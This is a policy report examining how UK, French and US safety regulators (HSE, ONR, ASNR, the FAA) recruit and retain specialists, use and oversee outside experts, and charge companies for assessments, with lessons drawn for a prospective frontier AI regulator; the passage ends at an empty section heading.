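Prospect argues that HSE's pay is no longer competitive with many comparable jobs, and that years of below-inflation rises have cut many staff's pay by 20 to 25% in real terms. HSE also abolished its pay progression system in 2013, so staff could no longer move up the pay range as they became more capable. But it had to offer new recruits salaries higher up the range to attract them, so some newcomers started on more than experienced inspectors earned.

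A union has an interest in showing that its members are underpaid, and some of its evidence is weak. Its chart of private sector pay compares the pay of HSE's general inspectors with the pay offered in six May 2022 adverts for health and safety managers and consultants. The chart provides little evidence about offshore process engineers or well specialists, whom HSE pays on different terms.

The union's staffing figures also need care. Prospect counts 1,651 inspectors of all kinds in 2003, 1,187 in 2010 and 974 in 2022, a fall of 41%. Government figures in another parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament show 1,495 frontline inspectors in 2009/10, including those who later moved to ONR. Prospect's 2010 figure therefore seems to leave out the nuclear inspectors. If its 2003 figure includes them, the 41% figure overstates the fall. The government also counted 978 inspectors in 2017/18, almost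 the same as Prospect's 974 in 2022, so most of the decline seems to have happened before 2018.

Even so, the main complaint is plausible. HSE would not need to pay offshore engineers a supplement if its ordinary salaries attracted them. The point about progression also seems right, whatever the exact figures, because a regulator that pays newcomers more than experienced staff gives its best assessors a reason to leave. ONR still offers pay progression for competence and has retention schemes for staff with niche skills.

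### How oil prices and new reactors affect retention

Prospect reports that retention at HSE varies with outside demand for its staff. For offshore specialists, that demand depends largely on the oil price. When the price is high, companies drill more wells, hire more engineers and can afford to offer inspectors better salaries. They are also likely to send the regulator more safety cases, so it can lose assessors when it has the most work for them.

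This seems to have happened in the early 2010s, when oil cost around $100 a barrel. HSE's offshore division was short of at least 15% of its inspectors from early 2010 to April 2013, according to Energy Voice. The government had a general ban on civil service recruitment at the time, so the oil price was probably not the only cause. Ministers eventually let HSE recruit 19 offshore inspectors despite the ban and offer a significant pay increase. Salaries for well inspectors then started at more than £87,000, about as much as HSE's offshore process engineers can earn in 2026 with the full supplement.

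Planned nuclear reactors have a similar effect, but over a longer period, because building a reactor takes years and the developer starts hiring long before the reactor generates electricity. In February 2016, ONR denied press reports that it lacked the resources to meet demand (ONR, 2016). It had 362 technical staff and said the team was fully staffed, but it expected to recruit constantly over the next few years as the industry's work increased. The same year, it projected that its frontline staff would grow by 10% a year until 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulator projects 10% annual growth in 'frontline' staff to 2020*.

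At that rate, 362 people would have become about 530 in four years, but ONR had only 411 regulators in June 2021. The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. ONR may have failed to find the people, or it may not have needed them because projects arrived late or not at all. A regulator could end up with too many assessors if it hires for an industry's announced plans, but it will have too few if it waits for the applications.

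### Building an offshore inspectorate after Piper Alpha

HSE took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy in April 1991 and had to build an inspectorate to assess a whole industry's safety cases. It placed its first advert on 14 March 1991 and received 533 applications, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. It advertised again in June and had another 500 applications by 24 July.

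Finding suitable people among the applicants took much longer. By January 1992, HSE had made only 39 formal offers, about one for every 26 applications. Nineteen of those people had started work, 16 were still considering the offer or negotiating a start date, and four had refused, according to Hansard (1992). Another 37 candidates were still going through the process. Because so few people refused, pay does not seem to have been the main obstacle at this stage. The delay came from selecting people and waiting for them to start.

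HSE planned to have 122 inspector posts by 1 April 1992, and on 15 January it had filled 82. More than three quarters of those 82 inspectors already worked for a regulator when they joined. Thirty-eight had come from the Department of Energy (a 39th had since retired), 25 had moved from other parts of HSE, and 19 were new recruits.

In July 1991, the ten HSE staff on loan to the division included three mines inspectors, two factory inspectors, a nuclear inspector and an agricultural inspector who managed the training. These inspectors could teach new colleagues how to inspect and enforce even if they had never worked on an oil platform themselves. A frontier AI regulator could borrow people from existing regulators for the same purpose, but it would probably struggle to find an equivalent of the Department of Energy's 39 inspectors, who already knew the industry.

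The government expected HSE to fill its 122 posts shortly after the April deadline. HSE then planned to add about 50 posts by April 1993 and to have around 200 inspectors by April 1994. Whether or not the division ever reached 200, it had only 107 FTE inspectors in April 2013.

HSE needed these people by November 1993, 32 months after the first advert, when the safety cases for existing installations were due. Anyone who joined in the spring of 1992 would still have been in their first two years when the cases arrived. HSE began recruiting almost a year before it started consulting on the new safety case regulations. A regulator that waits for its law to pass before it advertises will probably have to use trainees to assess its first safety cases.

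### Supplements and freedom over pay

A market supplement is probably the quickest way to make a regulator's jobs in a scarce discipline more attractive. The regulator can pay it only to the people it would otherwise lose, and withdraw it if demand for their skills falls. HSE's offshore supplement doesn't count towards the pension, and HSE reviews it every year as part of its October pay offer. These terms keep the cost down but make the supplement less attractive, because an engineer deciding whether to leave a permanent job in industry cannot count on the extra £10,000 lasting. Supplements can also cause resentment if, for example, a structural engineer works on the same safety case as a better-paid process engineer.

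*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended giving regulators freedom over pay by December 2026, so that they could raise salaries for roles that need strong technical judgement. Fingleton argued that poor pay is a false economy, since regulators without enough good scientists cause delays and make overcautious decisions that cost far more than better salaries would. He named the Environment Agency, Natural England and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator as bodies whose pay was often too low, but not ONR. The government has accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations, according to ONR's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026).

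This freedom could lead regulators to bid against each other for assessors. If ONR pays much more than the Environment Agency, some of its recruits may come from there, which would leave the two bodies together no better at assessing a new reactor. Higher pay would also increase the charges to companies, though for a large project a good assessor costs little compared with a few months' delay.

A regulator funded by industry is not necessarily free to decide its own hiring and pay. HSE recovers the cost of its offshore work from the industry, yet in 2013 it needed ministers' permission to hire inspectors and to pay them more. If possible, a new regulator's founding law should set out its power over pay, because otherwise the regulator may have to ask for an exemption during a shortage.

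### Training people from the start of their careers

A regulator can also recruit people early in their careers. ONR has degree apprentices, who work while they study nuclear engineering, and a junior grade of nuclear associates. These routes widen the pool of recruits and could in time produce assessors who have never drawn a salary from the industry.

However, they are slow and so far small. In June 2021 ONR had 22 regulatory specialists in the grade below inspector, including safeguards specialists as well as nuclear associates. Only one person moved from a support role to a regulatory one in 2021/22. Apprentices also lack the industry experience that makes other recruits valuable, and they need supervision from assessors who are already busy with safety cases.

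A regulator may lose the people it trains. Prospect reports that recently trained HSE staff, as well as experienced ones, are finding much better pay in the private sector. A trainee scheme therefore works best if newly qualified assessors get decent pay, since companies have most to gain by hiring them at that point. Such a scheme can help a regulator in its second decade, but is unlikely to produce assessors in time for its first safety cases.

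### Late-career hires and retirement

Engineers in their fifties are in some ways ideal recruits. They need little technical training, they have seen many designs succeed or fail, and a company's own engineers will find it hard to dismiss their opinions. Some may also accept lower pay in return for a good pension and more interesting work.

The drawback is that they soon retire, and if a regulator hired many of them at once, they retire at about the same time. HSE's offshore division may be an example. It recruited heavily in the early 1990s, and by 2013 many of its inspectors were close to retirement. A 40-year-old who joined in 1992 would have been 61 by then. In 2023 Prospect said HSE's Energy Division and chemicals division still had significant age problems, and 31% of all HSE staff were over 55.

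Opinions differ on how serious the problem is in nuclear regulation. In its interim report in August, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) warned of a "cliff edge" as experienced regulators retire before their successors have enough experience, and it was considering a temporary increase in ONR's capacity in response. ONR's headcount instead fell from 699 in March 2025 to 679 a year later. It spent less on staff than budgeted, largely because it made planned reductions sooner than expected.

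ONR reports that staff turnover was 6.1% in 2025/26, mainly from retirements and resignations, and that the departures caused no concern about capacity. But a regulator would also expect low turnover shortly before a large group retires. The rate also doesn't show how experienced the leavers were, and losing two of an organisation's three experts in one subject matters much more than 40 departures spread across it. ONR's plan to forecast its future workforce, starting with operational inspection, should show the risk of losing expertise more clearly if it includes each specialist's age and discipline.

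The most reliable protection is to hire successors before the experts leave, and to pay for both during the overlap. Fingleton also recommended using willing retirees as mentors and advisers, but warned against passing on outdated methods and overcautious habits. ONR has identified its lack of a central store of knowledge as a weakness and plans to introduce a knowledge management system in stages. Such a system can preserve the reasons for past decisions, but probably not the experience that lets a good assessor see what is missing from a safety case.

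A new regulator can avoid some of this trouble by recruiting people of different ages from the start. For example, it might pair each recruit in their late fifties with one in their thirties from the same discipline. The older recruit could lead the first assessments, and the younger one would have several years to learn from their older colleague.

### Secondments and conflicts of interest

In a secondment, a company lends an employee to the regulator for a fixed time, or the regulator lends one to the company. Fingleton wants more secondments through Interchange, an existing nuclear industry programme. He argues that secondments help regulators understand what it is like to run a nuclear site, which would make them less overcautious.

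The experience gained from secondments is useful, but it could also make a regulator too sympathetic to the companies. Someone on loan from a company will probably return to it, and may hesitate to find fault with a safety case written by their future manager. A secondee from the regulator may not come back, because some people in the industry treat Interchange as a way to recruit. It seems safer to use industry secondees for training, research and guidance than for decisions on safety cases. The regulator's own staff can go to companies more freely, as long as they don't assess the host's safety cases for some time afterwards.

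Permanent staff can have conflicts too. All 408 inspectors in the ministerial answer had worked in the nuclear industry, as had four of ONR's ten board members. This results from hiring for experience, and a regulator that refused to hire from the industry would lose most of the people able to do the job. ONR also recruits from other hazardous industries, which brings in people with fewer ties to the companies it regulates.

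A regulator can reduce the remaining risk with ordinary rules that keep assessors away from their former employer's cases for a few years, make them sell shares in companies they regulate, and require a second specialist to check the most important judgements. These rules are easy to apply in a large industry but harder when there are only a few companies, as in frontier AI. If a regulator had 30 specialist assessors and 10 of them came from one developer, it would have only 20 left to assess that developer's safety cases, and perhaps nobody in some disciplines. It would therefore need to watch how many people it hires from each company, and to recruit some assessors from universities and other industries even if they take longer to train.

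## How to use outside experts and still be able to judge their work

No regulator can employ an expert on everything. A safety case may depend on a calculation that comes up once in ten years, or several large cases may need the same specialist at once. The regulator can then buy the analysis from an engineering firm, a laboratory or a university, usually under a technical support contract. But a regulator that lacks the expertise to do the analysis may also be unable to judge its quality.

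### What an intelligent customer is

The nuclear industry calls an organisation that can judge the work of its outside experts an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines an intelligent customer as one that can understand when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and review and accept the result.

ONR wrote this guide for inspectors who assess nuclear licensees, because licensees contract out a lot of work that affects safety. It says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to the 2005 Buncefield oil depot explosion, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, and problems building reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland.

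A licensee that hires a firm to write its safety case must make sure that the firm is competent, uses a suitable method and starts from the right data. It must also understand the limits of the analysis and be able to challenge it and lead the presentation of the argument to ONR. But ONR does not require the licensee to know enough to do the detailed analysis itself. For example, an engineer who commissions a fire model should know that the result depends heavily on the assumed size of the gas leak and ask where that assumption came from, but does not need to be able to write the software.

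The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, applied the same idea to regulators in its 2013 guide, *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body*. The IAEA replaced the guide in 2018 but kept the requirement that a regulator be an intelligent customer.

### How far the test carries over to a regulator

Most of ONR's test also applies to regulators. A licensee cannot pass its legal responsibility for safety to a contractor, and under the IAEA's standards a regulator cannot pass on its responsibility for regulatory decisions either. The standards also require regulators to employ enough competent staff and to get outside advice where necessary.

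The 2013 guide also sets a minimum, which is that a regulator should have core competence in every core regulatory function, so that it can frame its requests for advice and understand and act on the answers. These functions are activities such as assessment and inspection, not technical disciplines, so a safety case regulator needs a stricter minimum. It has to cover every discipline its safety cases draw on, preferably with two people in each in case one leaves.

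A regulator should probably meet a stricter test than a licensee in some respects. ONR lets licensees count some long-term contractors and staff on loan from a parent company as part of their core capability. A regulator has more reason to use permanent employees, because its assessment may be the last independent check before the activity starts. It also has to worry more about whom else its contractors work for. A licensee may be glad to hire a firm that has worked for every other company in the industry, but if a regulator hires that firm, the firm may have to judge its own clients.

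Whatever a regulator buys, five tasks have to stay with its own staff:

- **Knowing what to ask.** Somebody has to notice that a claim in the safety case looks doubtful and that the answer could change the decision.
- **Setting the specification.** The regulator decides the question, the scope and the standard of evidence.
- **Supervising the work.** A member of staff follows the analysis while there is still time to correct it.
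- **Challenging the result.** Staff test the assumptions and compare the answer with other evidence.
- **Taking the decision.** The regulator decides how much weight to give the advice and answers for the outcome.

These tasks take time, so buying an analysis reduces the work for the regulator's own specialists but does not remove it. The IAEA says that outside experts should be at least as well qualified as staff doing similar work. The person supervising a contract will therefore often know less about the subject than the people doing the analysis, but must be confident enough to question them.

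### One contract from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to build a reactor that cools itself after it shuts down by the natural circulation of water. This example is invented, but its steps largely follow the IAEA's guidance. A specialist at the regulator suspects that the company's calculation overstates the water flow and wants an independent calculation using different software.

The specialist first writes down the question, such as whether the fuel would stay cool for three days if one cooling loop were blocked. They explain why the answer matters to the decision and check that the company cannot answer the question with evidence it already has. At this stage, the regulator should ask who first suggested the contract, because a firm that already works for the regulator has an interest in finding more problems to study, and the company under assessment may want to steer the work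 to a laboratory it knows.

The next step is the specification, which covers the scope, timetable, required expertise and what the contractor must deliver. The specialist should ask for the input files and a list of assumptions as well as a report, so that others can repeat the calculation. The regulator should not let a likely bidder draft the specification, since the bidder could tailor it to its own software. The specification should require every bidder to declare its links with the industry.

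The regulator then compares bids, and this is where it needs to look hardest for conflicts of interest. The IAEA lists several warning signs:

- The expert or firm has shares in the nuclear industry or receives funding from it.
- It belongs to an organisation that promotes nuclear technology.
- It advises a reactor designer, vendor or potential licensee on a closely related issue, even in another country.
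- It carries out joint research with an interested party.

The IAEA wants regulators to eliminate actual conflicts of interest, and to discuss and manage potential or perceived ones. A large firm may have separate teams working for regulators and for the companies they regulate. The regulator should check that these teams really are separate. If it cannot verify this, it should seek another opinion.

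Sometimes every suitable expert has a conflict of interest, because the few people who understand the subject already work with the industry. When this happens, the IAEA tells the regulator to monitor the work closely and check the advice for bias. Frontier AI is likely to have the same problem, including among the private organisations that evaluate models. It may help to hire two experts with different interests, such as one with ties to the company and one with ties to a competitor, and examine where they disagree.

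The contract should name the people who will do the work. In comments on *Draft Safety Guide DS429* (2011), the draft of the IAEA's 2013 guide, the UK pointed out that competence often lies with individuals and not with firms. It wanted regulators to be free to end a contract if those individuals left. Naming them also helps with conflicts of interest, because the contract can require the contractor to discuss any staff change that might affect its independence before making it.

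The contractor will also need the company's design data, some of which may be commercially secret. The company cannot withhold information that the regulator requires, but the regulator does not automatically have the right to pass it on. The IAEA advises regulators to tell the data's owner and agree on how the data will be protected. A regulator would be sensible to agree on standard terms before any safety case arrives, because a company could otherwise delay its own assessment by objecting to one contractor after another.

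During the work, the specialist should meet the contractor regularly and ask to see early results. Someone from the regulator should supervise any conversations the contractor needs to have with the company, so that the company does not mistake a contractor's remark for a regulatory requirement and finds it harder to influence the analysis. The regulator must not push the contractor towards a particular answer either.

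Suppose the contractor finds that the fuel would stay cool for only two days. Before accepting that figure, the specialist should check the work against the specification, find out which assumptions explain the difference from the company's result, and ask both sides to respond. If the contractor declared a conflict of interest at the start, the specialist should look especially hard at any assumptions that favour the contractor's other client.

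Finally, the regulator decides what to do, perhaps by requiring an additional water supply. It records how it used the advice and handled differing professional views. It should also record whether it would hire the contractor again. It is also worth checking whether the contractor has started to negotiate for work with the company before the decision is final, a possible conflict that is not on the IAEA's list.

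### What ONR spends on technical support

ONR budgeted £8.0 million for technical support in 2025/26 but spent £3.6 million. That spending was about 3.5% of its operating expenditure, while staff accounted for 74%. ONR spent another £2.6 million on external research and support.

| Year | ONR spending on technical support |
|---|---|
| 2021/22 | £2.9 million |
| 2022/23 | £1.0 million |
| 2023/24 | £1.2 million |
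| 2024/25 | £2.3 million |
| 2025/26 | £3.6 million |

ONR says it needed fewer contracts than it had expected for its generic design assessments of new reactors because of the timing of the programmes, the advice they required and the use of its own staff instead. It also says the £4.4 million underspend had minimal impact on the delivery of the assessments.

This explanation is plausible, since reactor companies often change their timetables. ONR's ability to do some of the work itself is a good sign, and BEIS also found in its 2022 review that ONR was respected for its technical ability. But ONR does not say how much of the underspend came from each cause, so we can't tell how much of it is evidence of ONR's capability and how much is postponed work that will still need doing.

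The figures show that a regulator can leave contract money unspent when the work does not arrive, whereas permanent staff must be paid anyway. But contractors have little reason to keep rare specialists available for a customer whose spending fell by about two thirds in one year and then more than tripled over the next three.

By a rough calculation, ONR buys little outside work compared with what its own roughly 410 regulators do. If contractors charge £1,000 a day (an invented figure), £3.6 million pays for 3,600 days, or about 16 people working 220 days a year. If supervising every five days of contract work takes one day of a specialist's time, those contracts need about three full-time staff. Spending the whole £8.0 million would have needed about seven. A regulator that doubles its contract budget during a busy year should therefore check that it has enough people to supervise the extra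 work.

### How France used a dedicated technical body

Some countries give this work to a permanent organisation with its own laboratories. Until the end of 2024, France's nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), relied on the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) for technical support, under the law and under agreements between the two bodies.

When IRSN and ASN merged, IRSN contributed 1,600 employees and ASN contributed 500 civil servants, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Not all of the 1,600 assessed safety cases, because IRSN also did research and monitored workers' exposure to radiation. In 2024 IRSN gave ASN 399 pieces of work, according to a presentation by their successor, ASNR (2025). These included 179 expert opinions, or more than three a week, for ASN's staff to understand and use.

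A dedicated body can keep rare specialists employed between cases and let them do research, which helps them stay expert. It also has fewer commercial conflicts of interest than an engineering firm. But a regulator that gets nearly all its analysis from one organisation may struggle to get a second opinion, and its own staff may get little practice doing calculations.

On 1 January 2025 France merged ASN and IRSN into a single authority, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR). The merger was meant to help the country cope with a revival of nuclear construction. The CGT, a French trade union confederation, opposed it, arguing in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* that whoever takes a decision should not control the risk assessment behind it. This is a serious objection, because a manager under pressure to approve a reactor might try to influence experts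 who work for the same organisation.

Parliament chose to keep expert assessment and decision-making separate inside ASNR. *Amendement n° CD429* (Fugit, 2024) required the authority's internal rules to define how the person responsible for the expert assessment would be kept distinct from the person responsible for the decision, and how the two would interact. ASNR's president explained the draft rules at a parliamentary hearing, recorded in *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (OPECST, 2025). The person coordinating the case and the person leading the expert assessment discuss each request and keep each other informed throughout. Experts can also raise safety concerns that nobody has asked them to examine.

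ASNR normally publishes expert opinions at the same time as its decisions. Outsiders can see whether a decision departed from the advice, but usually too late to influence it. Publishing the opinion earlier would better protect the experts from pressure, but could make it harder for the regulator to discuss the advice frankly before deciding.

It is too early to say whether the merger has improved ASNR's decisions. In March 2026 ASNR was still preparing to reorganise its core departments, and an international peer review is not due until 2027. ASNR still needs outside experts after the merger. It has kept its advisory groups of experts and adopted new rules for them in May 2026 in its *Décision n° CODEP-DFP-2026-026697* (2026). It also set up an ethics committee in December 2025. ASNR says one of the committee's main subjects is staff moving between the authority and the organisations it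 oversees.

The French experience suggests that, for a new regulator, experts' ability to disagree with the decision maker on the record matters more than whether they work inside or outside the organisation. A country with only a few safety cases a year would probably struggle to justify a dedicated body as large as France's.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than buying advice by authorising Boeing to have its own employees check, on the FAA's behalf, that parts of Boeing's aircraft met the safety rules. These employees had a conflict of interest because Boeing paid their salaries.

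Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The inspector general also found that FAA flight test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers were unfamiliar with the system. So some of the information had reached the FAA but not the people there who needed it to judge the design.

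The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019. It found that the FAA was too little involved with MCAS, and knew too little about it, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work on the system was adequate. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, while the Boeing organisation that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500. The panel recommended that the FAA review whether its office had enough experienced specialists. It also said that a lack of experienced engineers should not limit the FAA's decisions about which work to keep for itself.

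That last recommendation is a useful test for any regulator. Much of the delegated work was routine, so a ratio of 45 to 1,500 does not prove that oversight was inadequate. Delegation becomes dangerous when a regulator hands over a difficult question because nobody on its staff can answer it, since nobody on its staff can then check the answer.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the US House Transportation Committee described the FAA's oversight as grossly insufficient. It found problems beyond a lack of expertise. FAA specialists wanted the 737 MAX's rudder cables to be better protected against debris from a failed engine, but FAA managers sided with Boeing. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did work delegated by the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

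Inquiries differed on whether delegation was to blame. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system, including delegation, was effective, although it recommended improvements. Ending delegation would also have forced the FAA to hire a great many engineers. Congress kept delegation but tightened the controls on it.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do delegated work and to assign its own specialists to advise them. It prohibited companies from interfering with these employees. Before the FAA delegates findings on new safety-critical features, it must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act authorised money to recruit and keep specialists in fields such as software and human factors,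 because the other controls would not work without people able to apply them.

### Signs that a regulator can no longer judge the work

A regulator can gradually lose the ability to judge outside experts' work. Its specialists retire, contractors take over their calculations, and the remaining staff spend their time managing contracts. Managers may not notice for years because the reports keep arriving on time.

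One sign that a regulator can't judge its contractors' work is that staff accept their reports unchanged. A good report may need no changes, but a regulator that has bought 30 reports on difficult subjects and questioned none of their assumptions is probably not checking them properly. The comments staff send back are also worth reading, because comments about deadlines and formatting don't show that anyone has examined the analysis.

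Another sign is that nobody can rerun a key calculation. The regulator's staff should be able to do a simplified check by hand and explain which inputs matter most, even if the regulator does not own all the software. They should also hold the files another contractor would need to repeat the full analysis. If only the original contractor can repeat it, the regulator has no practical way to get a second opinion.

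Other signs are easier for an outsider to spot. The contractor may write the specification for its own next contract, or the regulator may need the contractor at a meeting to explain why the regulator rejected a company's argument. The regulator may also renew a contract mainly because no one else understands the earlier work. ONR expects licensees to plan for the loss of a specialised contractor, and a regulator could do the same by asking who would take over each contract if the firm withdrew the following month.

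The best way for a regulator to stay able to judge contractors' work is to have its own staff do some of the analysis, even when a contractor could do it faster. It might keep one calculation in ten in-house, or place a junior specialist in the contractor's team for part of each project. This costs more in the short term, but it gives staff recent experience of the work they have to judge.

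## How to charge companies for assessment

HSE and ONR charge companies the full cost of regulating them, including overheads, and make no profit. The British government treats this approach, called full cost recovery, as the standard for public fees, according to a Treasury minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The main argument for it is that whoever creates a risk should pay for regulating it. It also lets a regulator grow with its industry without competing for tax revenue.

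### The Treasury's rules

HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires public bodies to set most charges at full cost. It also restricts overcharging some companies to undercharge others, known as cross-subsidy. For example, a regulator that wanted to halve a start-up's bill could not simply add the difference to an oil major's.

The Treasury normally classes cross-subsidised charges as taxes, even if the total matches the cost of the service, so ministers must decide on them explicitly and Parliament must approve them. It usually treats compulsory levies as taxes too, including payments for licences from a regulator, though it may let the regulator keep the money. A levy on technology firms would therefore need clear authority in law.

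Public bodies must publish their charges, full costs and any subsidy every year, and good practice is to review charges at least annually. The National Audit Office's *Financial management of fees and charges* (2025) found that only four of the seven fee-charging services it examined met their cost recovery targets in 2023/24, and that none of the bodies responsible met all the disclosure requirements. In June 2026 HM Treasury reminded senior officials, in *Service Level Costing & Income* (2026), to base fees on robust costs for each service.

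### How HSE charges by the hour

HSE charges companies an hourly rate, set in advance, for the hours its staff record. On 1 April 2026, with its minister's approval, it raised the offshore rate from £322 to £332 and the COMAH rate from £212 to £218 (HSE, 2026).

Most of what HSE does for a particular offshore installation is chargeable, but there are exceptions.

| HSE charges the offshore operator for | HSE does not charge the operator for |
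|---|---|
| Assessing safety cases and requests for exemptions | General advice that it can give quickly, such as by phone |
| Advice on a specific case before submission | Auditing a contractor's whole business |
| Inspections and investigations | Prosecution work after a court issues a summons (England and Wales) |
| Preparing and serving enforcement notices | Defending a notice after the company appeals |
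| Visits offshore, from check-in to landing back on shore | Other travelling time |

HSE charges for serving a notice even if the company later wins its appeal. This seems hard to justify, since the company then pays for the regulator's mistake. At chemical sites, HSE does not charge for handling disputes about bills or operators' formal challenges to its regulatory decisions. This is sensible because companies would be less willing to object if objecting added to the bill.

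Charging for advice before submission may lead small operators to submit worse cases. HSE encourages companies to discuss difficult issues early, because the assessment timetable is tight, but it charges them for any extended discussion. A large operator will probably pay for a few hours' advice to avoid a rejected case, but a small one may be tempted to save the money.

The rate covers much more than an inspector's salary. HSE builds it from six kinds of cost:

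- the pay of the staff who do the work, their line managers and their support staff
- the pay of staff who plan the work and check its consistency and quality
- administration, including offices, IT, travel and training
- corporate services such as finance and human resources
- capital charges, including depreciation and insurance
- guidance, consultation with the industry and industry-specific research

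HSE invoices companies quarterly and expects payment within 30 days. Each offshore invoice names the inspector and gives the date, the activity and the number of hours. At chemical sites, HSE charges for outside contractors at actual cost, as a separate item, and the environmental regulator sends its own invoice.

### Why the offshore rate is higher

Part of the difference comes from higher offshore pay. An offshore process engineer at the middle of the advertised range costs HSE about £107,000 a year, compared with about £76,000 for an onshore process safety inspector at the middle of theirs, including pension contributions and the full supplement.

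Suppose each of them works about 1,630 hours a year and can charge half that time to companies. The £31,000 difference then comes to about £38 per chargeable hour, or a third of the £114 gap between the two rates. The one-half share is invented, but pay is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The rest probably comes from overheads. HSE's *Consultation on Proposed Changes to Cost Recovery* (2024) explains that the indirect costs in each rate are specific to that regime, so chemical companies do not help pay for offshore guidance and research. The offshore inspectorate is smaller, so it has fewer chargeable hours to cover any fixed costs. Working offshore also adds the cost of survival training.

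HSE's other rates fit this explanation. HSE (2026) currently charges £253 an hour for wind and marine energy but only £149 for explosives. HSE uses some of its offshore oil and gas specialists to regulate wind farms, so wind companies pay for scarce expertise too.

A frontier AI regulator should expect the same effect. Its specialists would be expensive, and few companies would share the cost of writing guidance and doing research.

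### An invoice for the 300-hour case

At these rates, the 300-hour safety case in the earlier worked example would cost £99,600 offshore.

| Work | Hours | Offshore, at £332 | COMAH, at £218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading and findings | 224 | £74,368 | £48,832 |
| Questions and answers | 32 | £10,624 | £6,976 |
| Managing the case | 44 | £14,608 | £9,592 |
| Total | 300 | £99,600 | £65,400 |

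If the specialists doubled their sample in all eight topics, the offshore bill would rise to £152,720. The largest example in HSE's guide, the 1,110-hour assessment of a cylindrical production vessel, would cost about £369,000 at today's rate.

These sums exclude inspection. A typical offshore inspection takes about 30 days of staff time, which would cost the company a further £74,000.

### How ONR divides up its costs

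ONR has no fixed hourly rate. It adds up what it has spent and divides the total among the companies and government departments it works for. ONR's *How we charge for nuclear regulation* (2024) separates the spending into three kinds:

- **Direct costs** are the costs of work for a particular site, group of sites or government body, such as inspecting a site or assessing its safety case.
- **Indirect costs** are those that ONR cannot attribute to one payer, such as offices, IT and setting standards.
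- **Pass-through costs** are bills that ONR passes on at cost to the company concerned, such as technical support contracts and security vetting.

The charge to one company is:

Charge = P + s × (D + I)

Here P is the company's pass-through costs, s is its share of the days that ONR's staff record against all payers, D is ONR's total direct costs and I is its total indirect costs.

ONR gives an illustrative example in which it spends £50 million, made up of £10 million in pass-through costs, £30 million in direct costs and £10 million in indirect costs. Dutyholder 1 accounts for 5% of the recorded days, so it pays 5% of the direct costs (£1.5 million) and indirect costs (£0.5 million). It also pays £3.0 million in pass-through costs, for a total bill of £5.0 million.

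Under this method, a company's bill depends partly on how much work ONR does for other companies. Suppose a company that accounts for 10% of the days cancels its project, and ONR's direct and indirect costs stay at £40 million. Dutyholder 1 now accounts for 5 of every 90 days instead of 5 of every 100, so its share of those costs rises from £2.0 million to about £2.2 million, although ONR has done no more work for it.

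In practice ONR would move some of the staff to other jobs, but the example shows that when work falls, ONR's method passes the shortfall on to the remaining companies straight away. HSE fixes its rate in advance, so HSE itself would be short of money until it could raise the rate.

### What ONR spent and received in 2025/26

ONR spent £105.7 million in 2025/26, and about 93% of its income came from the nuclear industry.

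| Source of income | 2025/26 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear industry | £98.5 million |
| Government grants | £4.6 million |
| Government payments for work on advanced nuclear technologies | £0.8 million |
| Other | £1.6 million |
| Total | £105.5 million |

The grants pay for work that ONR may not charge to the industry, such as fire safety and parts of transport regulation.

ONR's accounts can also be used for a rough comparison with HSE's rates. ONR spent about £97 million, excluding technical support, external research and security vetting. If its roughly 410 regulators each recorded half of 1,630 hours against particular payers, the cost was about £290 an hour. A 300-hour assessment would then cost about £87,000, which is between HSE's COMAH and offshore figures. A company would probably pay a similar amount for the same number of hours under either regulator, even though their methods are very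 different.

### Can companies predict and challenge their bills?

A company regulated by HSE knows the hourly rate but not how many hours it will be charged for. HSE says it cannot give any real indication of what an investigation will cost, because it cannot plan one. A company regulated by ONR does not know its final cost per hour either, since ONR recalculates the cost shares every month from the year's spending so far.

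In March 2026, the UK government called ONR's model inflexible and said it created budget uncertainty for both the regulator and the industry. ONR defends charging for actual costs as much less risky than using fixed unit costs. That is true for ONR, which can recover whatever it spends, but a company setting a budget may prefer a fixed price even if it pays slightly more on average. ONR is trying to improve its forecasts and hopes to give companies multi-year budgets.

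Companies can also dispute a charge within ten days of the date of ONR's invoice. ONR's finance director then reviews the calculation and the time records. ONR aims to finish this review within 30 days. If the company is still dissatisfied, it can appeal to ONR's senior leadership team, whose decision is final. The company must pay the undisputed part of the bill during the dispute.

This procedure should catch a day's work recorded against the wrong site. It is less convincing as a check on whether ONR needed to do the work, because ONR's own managers decide both stages. In HSE's offshore regime, a review group that includes industry representatives considers disputes about operational matters that affect charging. If the group cannot agree, the dispute goes to senior HSE officials.

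An independent reviewer would be fairer, provided they could examine only whether the hours charged were reasonable, and not the safety judgement. Otherwise a company could use a billing dispute to reopen a decision it disliked.

### Paying staff before the money arrives

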